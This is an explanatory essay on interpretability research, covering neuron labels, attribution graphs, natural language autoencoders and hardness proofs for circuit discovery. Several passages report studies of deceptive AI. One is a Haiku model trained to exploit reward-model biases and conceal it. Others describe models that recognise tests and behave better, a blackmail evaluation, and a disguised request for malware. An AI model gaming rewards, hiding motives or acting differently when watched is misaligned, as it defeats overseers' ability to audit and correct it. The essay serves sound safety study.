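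Better tools surely account for part of the rise. GPT-4 wrote the labels in 2023, and they were worse than those people wrote, while Cammarata worked with far more capable AI systems. As an example of what these systems can catch, he describes a neuron in a recent large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and on some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali and found "pr" there too.

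The standard has also changed. To score well in 2023, a label had to predict how strongly a neuron would fire on each word, but a neuron can have "one main job" even if nobody can make that prediction. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and does not consider it a significant change to the big picture.

Cammarata concedes in a footnote that the share of neurons with one meaning depends on whether weak activations count and on what one views as "one thing". He mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, so it has several related meanings unless only strong activations count. He would have preferred not to give a single score, but early readers felt lost without one. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered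 strong activations.

So the 90% is an estimate of how often one person, with good tools, finds a coherent pattern in a neuron's strong activations. If it holds up, this result matters, because Bricken and colleagues had given the median neuron in their small model a score of 0. But it is much weaker than a claim that 90% of neurons have labels that would let someone predict what they will do.

### Do weak activations matter?

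Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they hardly affect what a model does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most of a neuron's influence comes from the highest 3% and lowest 3% of its activations.

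This seems to contradict *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which found that a neuron's influence is spread fairly evenly across strong and weak activations. The two papers studied different networks with different methods, so both findings may hold for their own cases.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of ordinary models, the share was smaller in larger models. In Google's Gemma 3, it dropped from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

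The falling share supports Tigges and colleagues, because most of a large model's neurons do little on any one token. The rising number makes it harder to follow what the model is doing, since even with perfect labels, an account of one token would have hundreds of thousands of entries. The reply also found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked clean partly because of how tokens were sorted into groups before reaching them. It had not yet tested this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

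An average error can also hide rare failures. If a model needs certain weak activations only in one unusual situation, deleting them will barely change its average performance. Zhou and colleagues had shown the same problem with their unit for beds.

### Looking at what a neuron writes

All of these audits concern, at least in part, what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, using a tool called the J-lens to interpret its output vector. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

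One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't explain the connection.

If one pole of a neuron stood for two unrelated things, the neuron would have to push the model towards both whenever that pole was active, because its output vector is fixed. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to relate neurons in different parts of a model.

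Third, Shone and Dunlap report that facts are distributed across many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Some researchers had thought that facts were spread illegibly across the network, because it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The arrangement Shone and Dunlap describe is closer to what Olah called composition than to superposition, because each part has a plain meaning even though no part holds the whole fact.

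The 1% can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that helps to write "John" in many unrelated situations easily passes Shone and Dunlap's test, but an overseer who knows that it fired learns little about whether the model is thinking of hackers or apostles. An output label can also fail to match a part's role in the model's answer, as Ahmad and colleagues found with their labels for truth and falsity. Shone and Dunlap's experiments that switch neurons off address this problem more directly than labels alone do.

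*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and their J-lens readings. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results compare well with those for SAE entries on AxBench, which did worse than a simple word count when researchers chose them by their labels, though the tasks were different.

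Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study "unlearning", in which developers train a model to lose hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Neurons can be useful even if only some of them have clear meanings, since an auditor can pick the ones that do.

### A test that could settle the matter

Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on AxBench, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's report. Even many good examples do not show how well the same procedure would work on neurons that were not hand-picked, or how often it would find a pattern in something meaningless.

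Potts spoke in October, and the companion paper from November partly answers the objection. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then gave only the descriptions to another model. The model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage was one that made a neuron fire or random text. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. The researchers could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

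The repair test is especially valuable because the model can recover only if the description is right about where the neuron fires. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Random text is an easy comparison for a rare topic, since a passage about Colorado is easy to tell from a recipe or a football report. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge makes mistakes 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, but also 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right.

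A stricter test would start from neuron poles chosen at random, before anyone knows which look clean. One person or AI system would study each pole and write a label of limited length. Someone else would then use only that label to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each of a set of new texts. The texts would include weak activations as well as strong ones, and near misses, such as other American states for a Colorado neuron, because labels that are slightly too broad or too narrow give wrong predictions on these. The label "days of the week", which Huang and colleagues tested, would fail this test.

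The same people would have to label random directions, SAE entries and neurons from an untrained network without knowing which were which. These controls matter because Heap and colleagues found that accurate but trivial labels earned high scores on random networks. If labels for the trained network's neurons predicted activations much better than labels for any of the controls, that would support Cammarata's reading. If they worked only for strong activations, the 90% figure would need that qualification. By late November, the team behind the LessWrong reply had announced a labelling study of the 90% claim but had not published it.

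The choice of texts also matters for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers hoped interpretability would help them anticipate harmful behaviour nobody had yet seen. A label that holds for ordinary web pages may fail on the strange inputs where such behaviour is most likely. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and describe a neuron for Colorado that on rare occasions responds to tornadoes.

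### Readable words in an unread book

Even a complete set of accurate labels would leave out how neurons work together. In Nanda's deliberately silly example, as Hindustan Times gives it, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. At the shares given in the LessWrong reply, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form nearly 900 billion pairs. Most pairs will not matter, but no one can tell from the labels alone which ones do.

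Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, makes a similar complaint. According to *Media Monitor*, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The figure depends on how one measures understanding, but it can be true even if most neurons have good labels, because knowing what individual neurons represent doesn't explain how the neurons work together.

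Cammarata expects the connections to become easier to read as researchers add labels. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece that is fitted narrows down where the others can go. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. A researcher who looks directly for "deception" may miss the smaller mechanisms that combine to produce it, whereas someone with a full map could find them. Tigges and colleagues offer some support for this by sorting a neuron's activations into a small number of roles, based on which neurons drive it and which use its output. A researcher can then use the surrounding circuit to determine which of several meanings applies.

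The essay ends by suggesting that studying neurons and their circuits might be most of what interpretability needs. Cammarata calls this last step highly speculative and the essay as a whole a working hypothesis. One OpenAI employee was less cautious, and predicted that the news would make even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, less pessimistic. Yudkowsky replied with a critical parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions, though Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky became very slightly more hopeful.

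The jigsaw comparison works best if each neuron interacts strongly with only a few others. Arora and colleagues' results on subject–verb agreement are less encouraging on this point than their short lists of neurons suggest. About 200 neurons could reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly when the researchers left the connections between them intact. But when they tried to reduce the connections as well, starting from the thousand most important neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

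## Can a behaviour be traced through the whole network?

A label describes what one part of a network responds to or promotes. To explain an answer, a researcher also has to show how the parts worked together to produce it. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for doing this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

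### A stand-in for the neurons

The researchers regarded most neurons as polysemantic, so they trained a substitute to trace instead, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts a block of neurons' output from its input, so it imitates a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a layer's activations. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a large dictionary of entries, only a few of which are active at once. Each entry in the cross-layer version reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million entries, with an average of 235 active on each token.

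A replacement model is a network with the transcoder in place of its neurons. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the cases tested, which included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. That match is too poor for studying the original, so the researchers make two corrections for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run, and at every layer they add an error term equal to the difference between the neurons' actual output and the transcoder's prediction. These corrections force the replacement to give exactly the same output as the original, so this agreement is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

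The next step is to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active entries, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible next tokens. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one node on another is simple to calculate:

contribution = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The contributions to an entry add up to its total input. Suppose an entry that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a "Texas" entry (activation 4, weight 0.5), 3 from a "say a capital" entry (activation 3, weight 1) and 1 from an error term. Five sixths of the input comes from entries the graph can account for, and the other sixth comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

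Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. A graph's completeness score roughly measures how much of the input to the important nodes it accounts for. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. The researchers then group nodes with related meanings by hand, which makes the graph easier to read but loses more detail.

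The graph describes the replacement, so any conclusions drawn from it about the original model are only hypotheses. The researchers test them by changing groups of entries in the original model. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the "Texas" group and activated a "California" group taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes the result more convincing.

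### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that entries for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model, which produces one word at a time, to reach the end of the second line before looking for a word that rhymed and made sense.

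The researchers then changed the activations at that point. When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added an entry for "green", taken from another poem, the likely last word changed. The same change at any other token had no effect. They also put "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In a couplet about moonlight, adding "green" changed the end of the line from "the peaceful night" to "the meadow's verdant green".

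The rest of the line changed to suit its new ending. In the carrot poem, the "rabbit" entries at the line break also helped to produce the word "like", and suppressing them led to a different phrase that suited "habit". These experiments show that what the network represents at the line break can affect both the last word and the words leading up to it, which can reasonably be called "planning". They show much less about how common this is, because the researchers found entries for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned the other poems, or the dictionary may have lacked entries for the words it planned.

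### Adding 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is a rare case in which researchers can test an entry on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and charted when each entry was active. For 36 + 59, they found several calculations running in parallel. One combined the rough sizes of the two numbers into an estimate near 92. Another used only the last digits, where an entry for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promoted answers ending in 5. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95.

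Suppressing the entries for the final 6 disrupted the calculation of the last digit but left the estimate mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But when the researchers suppressed the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. So the experiments support the separation between size and last digit more strongly than any exact account of what happens when one part fails.

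The same entry for 6 plus 9 was active in texts that contained no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped it for the entry for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. We learn much more from an experiment like this than from a label, because it shows the same mechanism operating where few people would have thought to look.

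Ameisen and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar collection of rough rules by studying neurons, so the account does not depend entirely on the transcoder. But even with addition, they mislabelled several entries when they judged them only by passages of ordinary text. For example, they thought the entry for 6 plus 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusal, where nobody can chart every case.

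Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph for this conversation contained the same rough estimates and last-digit entries as before. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, but had learned to add in a different way.

### Three prompts out of four

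Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many failures come from attention, which the method copies without explaining. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not how the model found it, which is the interesting part. In this case, researchers already knew from simpler models that the model attends to whatever followed "Aunt" last time. The gap is more serious with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the graph shows that the model answered "B" because something marked B as correct, but not how the model identified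 1945 as the right year.

The error terms can hide a computation completely. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with odd spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and reconstructed this prompt poorly. Haiku's normalised reconstruction error averaged 21.7%, but the errors can be largest on strange inputs, where an overseer most needs an explanation.

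A graph also leaves out inactive entries, though their inactivity can matter. Haiku tends by default to say that it can't answer, and entries for familiar people and things suppress this tendency. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, a researcher would need to know why the "can't answer" entries were inactive, and there are tens of millions of inactive entries to consider.

Finally, the replacement can use different mechanisms from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The long chains of causes that people hope to trace through a whole network are therefore less reliable than single steps.

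Other researchers can now check this work. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for drawing the graphs of popular open models, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Arora and colleagues later found the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a Llama model, using neurons instead of a transcoder. Finding the same steps in a different model with a different method is good support for this particular mechanism. It does not show how many of the other three quarters of prompts a better method could trace.

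### Turning activations into sentences

Graphs take trained people a long time to read. In May 2026 Anthropic published a different approach, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). An NLA describes a single activation in a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

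The researchers first train both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the verbalizer starts out writing readable English. They then train the pair to reduce the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². They measure success by the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The pairs start at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reach 0.6 to 0.8.

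NLA descriptions have already been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and often before anything in the question hinted at it. The researchers suspected that some training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such data. They also repeated the carrot poem with Opus 4.6, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

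### Good reconstruction, false descriptions

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, people can reliably pick out a tall man by calling him Tiny, as long as they all know the nickname. In one case, an NLA's verbalizer described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. If the verbalizer tends to name that chronicle whenever an activation concerns Korean royal history, the reconstructor can learn what the name stands for and rebuild the activation well. The training rewards the pair for this even though the description is false.

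Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. The reconstructor evidently relies on the words' ordinary meaning rather than a secret code, but it can use a false statement about the right subject almost as well as a true one.

False statements are very common in NLA descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the claims of four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models against the texts that produced the activations. For each NLA, the texts contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Yet a language model that read only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions therefore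 contain a lot of correct information about the general subject, along with invented detail.

More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, two of which were among those four, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They limited the growth in false claims and kept most of the gain in useful information by rewarding the verbalizer for narrowing down the whole range of activations that fit its description.

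Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions at least favour the truth over a close alternative. The test used the NLA's own reconstructor to compare each description with the real activation, an advantage no human overseer would have. An activation's own description matched it better than descriptions of other activations did in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one false claim edited in, the original matched better only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this could easily be luck. The test also treats the NLA's original description as true. Many claims in these descriptions are false, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, and the result may understate what the reconstructor can do.

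All of these checks concern claims that can be verified by reading the text. An overseer mostly wants to know about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which nobody can verify this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes that recur over several tokens more than single details, and confirming anything important by another method.

### An audit with a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs can uncover something a model conceals, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model tries to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its developers gave it invented research about 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it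 was doing so.

Lindsey and colleagues had already traced part of this motive with a transcoder. One entry for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they presented the same questions without the conversation format. Suppressing a group of such entries lowered the probability that the model would start adding an unrequested rhyme to a poem, from about 48% to 12%. However, they had trained the transcoder on data that included the invented research, and auditors of a real model may not have the data that made it misbehave.

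The new test therefore used an NLA trained only on general data, although it started as a copy of the target and so may have inherited some knowledge of the research. The auditor, an AI agent, could question the target and use various tools. It won if it identified the single motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor won in 12 to 15% of attempts with the NLA and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. These rates come from repeated attempts on one model with one motive, so they do not show what share of all hidden motives NLAs would find.

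This is a real improvement in an auditor's chance of finding a hidden motive, but finding nothing is still weak evidence that there is none. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and your audit would detect one 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still about 8.6%. Ten independent audits that found nothing would lower it to about 2%, but repeated audits with the same NLA are not independent. In this experiment, NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models, no matter how many times they were run.

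Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, because such a model may behave better than usual. On a popular set of programming problems, the descriptions showed such signs in 26% of cases, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it in writing. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

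### Could interpretability prove that a model is safe?

Some hopes for interpretability depend on meeting this strictest standard, ruling a behaviour out. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), suggests that looking inside models might let people systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), instead of discovering them one at a time. A related argument is that a deceptive AI can easily fake good behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes, so safety has to rest on reading those processes.

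Neel Nanda used to accept this argument. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a personal essay prompted by Amodei's, he argues that interpretability cannot meet the standard the argument sets for behavioural tests either. Interpretability tools make errors and may miss things because of superposition. Researchers usually have no known right answer to check the findings against. Above all, finding evidence of deception is much easier than proving that there is none, since a researcher can always have missed something. Nanda also doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

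By high reliability Nanda means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and is pessimistic about reaching it for AI far more intelligent than people. Nanda still wants interpretability among a range of imperfect safeguards, because it may catch things that other methods miss. The prediction covers only human research, since Nanda does not feel able to guess what thousands of AI researchers might discover. That exception matters more now than in 2025, because AI systems do a growing share of the work in this field.

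### Useful now, or complete later

This view led Nanda's team at Google DeepMind to give up trying to reverse engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team said it would instead work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on tasks with a clear result. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need a complete account of the model to do this. However, the change only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate could be different if the model had no such awareness.

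The team also regrets how it spent much of 2024. It improved the reconstruction scores of SAEs without learning what SAEs were good for, because nobody could say how much a smaller but non-zero error mattered. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on SAE entries would cope better with unfamiliar data. This prediction turned out to be mostly false. Some readers objected that researchers who choose projects for their foreseeable benefits will miss deep discoveries, and that the field seems to have given up on solving the problem. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps.

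Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each printed value gives a little information and can mislead, whereas a debugger shows everything at once and often reveals that several assumptions were wrong. Someone who understands why a safety method works can tell when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may be very different from today's.

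Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding even though nobody has defined it exactly. One test is to replace a network's activations with those predicted from the explanations and check whether the network still performs well. Tigges and colleagues' repair experiment applied this kind of test to single neurons. Every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests Gao could think of. Gao takes this as a sign of a lot of room for improvement, and hopes to begin with a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

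The first reply to Gao's essay argues that the goal is unattainable because AI systems take in more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar argument. Answering one question at a time does not avoid the problem, because to be sure of an answer you have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network would overturn it. Self-repair, in which one part takes over when another fails, makes this difficult in practice as well as in theory. I find this more convincing as an objection to certainty than to Gao's research, since a debugger is useful even to programmers who never prove their programs correct. But it does mean that the hope of ruling out deception depends on how much the explanation leaves unexplained.

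### How large a remainder is too large?

Suppose researchers have an account of a model that predicts its behaviour correctly on all but a fraction ε of inputs. Then

rate of bad behaviour ≤ rate the account predicts + ε

If the account predicts no bad behaviour and ε is 0.1%, the true rate is at most one in a thousand. Across a billion requests, that allows a million bad responses. Guaranteeing fewer than one would require an ε below one in a billion. The guarantee also covers only inputs like those on which the researchers measured ε. A model that behaves well when it detects a test could pass all the measurements and misbehave afterwards. People who write jailbreaks also deliberately look for unusual inputs.

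Transcoders and NLAs do not provide even this kind of guarantee. Researchers report how much of the activations these methods rebuild, but a small part of an activation can determine what the model does. Suppose a layer's activation is (10, 0.3), and the model deceives the user whenever the second number exceeds 0.2. An explanation that rebuilds the activation as (10, 0) misses only 0.09% of its squared length, but wrongly implies that the model will not deceive the user. To derive a guarantee from the size of the missing part, researchers would also need to know how strongly that part can affect the later layers.

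One reader of Nanda's essay proposed an attractive way round this. If people understand 99.9% of a model, they can run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contains. Leaving out the rest would make the system less capable instead of less safe. Today's explanations are nowhere near good enough for this. The replacement for Anthropic's small model matched the original on only half of the test tokens, and the attribution graphs match their models exactly only because the researchers put the unexplained part back in.

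Others in the same discussion doubted that even 99.9% would be enough. One thought that existing explanations account for only about 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they address. Another pointed out that an SAE can carry information in the exact values of its entries, which nobody reads, or in entries that don't quite mean what their labels suggest. So even the part that people think they understand may be partly unexplained. A very long list of rules could also produce something nobody expected, even if each rule made sense.

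## Do mathematical results rule interpretation out?

Today's tools leave part of every large network unexplained, and better tools may shrink that part. A mathematical proof could show that there is a limit no tool can pass, and several people think they have such a proof. Their results concern how long it takes to find an explanation, whether there is only one, and whether any explanation could predict a network's behaviour without running it. But most of these results are about worst-case networks or all possible programs, so applying them to a particular trained network takes a further argument.

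### Finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, analysed a question that comes up whenever researchers look for a circuit: given a network, one input and a number u, is there a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on that input when all the other neurons are removed? They call such a set a locally sufficient circuit. A globally sufficient circuit must match the network on every possible input.

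A large number of possible circuits doesn't by itself make finding the right one hard. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten, too many to try one by one, but an algorithm may not need to try them all. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, gives the example of navigation software, which finds the shortest route between two places without trying every route. To prove that circuit finding is hard, one has to show that no similarly efficient method exists for it.

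Adolfi and colleagues proved that both versions of the question are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method to solve it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such a method, but this assumption, written P ≠ NP, is unproved.

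One of their proofs turns a known NP-hard problem, Clique, into a question about circuits. Suppose you want to know whether a crowd includes k people who all know one another. In outline, you build a network with an input unit, a unit for each person, a unit for each pair who know each other, and an output unit. A pair's unit is active only if the units for both people are active. The output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pairs are active, which is the number of pairs among k people. (If the whole crowd has fewer pairs than that, the answer is obviously no.) Now ask whether the network has a sufficient circuit of

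k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons. After the input, the output and the required pairs, there is room for only k people, and k people can account for that many pairs only if they all know one another. For k = 3, the network has a sufficient circuit of eight neurons exactly when the crowd contains three mutual acquaintances. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also solve Clique, and with it everything else in NP.

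Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within, say, 50 neurons of the smallest. If one could, we could run it on 51 joined copies of a network whose smallest circuit is hard to find. With a total error of at most 50 neurons, it would have to solve at least one copy exactly. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, taking longer for smaller percentages, and several kinds of method that are only usually right. These theorems leave open whether some fast method always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size, which would be good enough for many purposes.

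### Harder and easier questions

The same researchers later extended the analysis to many other questions. Earlier work, such as *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), had mostly asked which parts of an input settle a network's decision. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked about the neurons. Some of their results for a single input, or for a fixed set of inputs, are:

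| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| At most k neurons that carry one input's output over to others when their activations are copied across | NP-complete |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set | Hard in general, feasible for small sets |
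| A sufficient circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be indispensable | Polynomial time |
| Neurons that are active on every example of a concept and inactive on every counterexample | Polynomial time |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard but still in NP, so a proposed answer is easy to check. They can be translated into SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. SAT is hard in the worst case, but programs for solving it work reasonably well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them.

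Finding a small circuit that works on every input is harder still. Even checking that a proposed circuit does so may mean searching all possible inputs for a counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers find circuits that match a network on their test data but not on other data.

A hard problem can become manageable if the difficult part depends only on a small quantity. Suppose you want to choose k people from a crowd so that every pair of acquaintances includes at least one of them. At least one person from each uncovered pair has to be chosen, so there are two options at each step and at most 2ᵏ possibilities in all. For k = 10 that is 1,024, however large the crowd. Computer scientists believe that Clique has no method of this kind. Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding small sufficient circuits is at least as hard in this respect, so it doesn't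 help much to keep the network shallow or to look only for tiny circuits.

The question about indispensable neurons is much easier. Suppose a network of eight neurons shows some behaviour that disappears when all eight are silenced. Suppose also that the behaviour survives when neurons 1 to 4 are silenced, fails when 1 to 6 are silenced, and survives when 1 to 5 are silenced. Neurons 6, 7 and 8 are therefore sufficient, and removing neuron 6 from that circuit breaks it. Finding this circuit took three tests, and doubling the number of neurons would add only one more. Neurons 7 and 8 may be unnecessary, however, which is why Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal.

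They suggest that a popular automated method, which tests components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the behaviour, succeeds because it finds circuits of this sort. That would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the method's settings.

### What the refuted hypothesis supported

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other hardness results depend. The hypothesis held that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes a method that counts the solutions exactly in subexponential time, with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) puts the running time at roughly exp(n/√log n). Ignoring constant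 factors, that is still about 10¹⁶⁵ steps for 1,000 variables.

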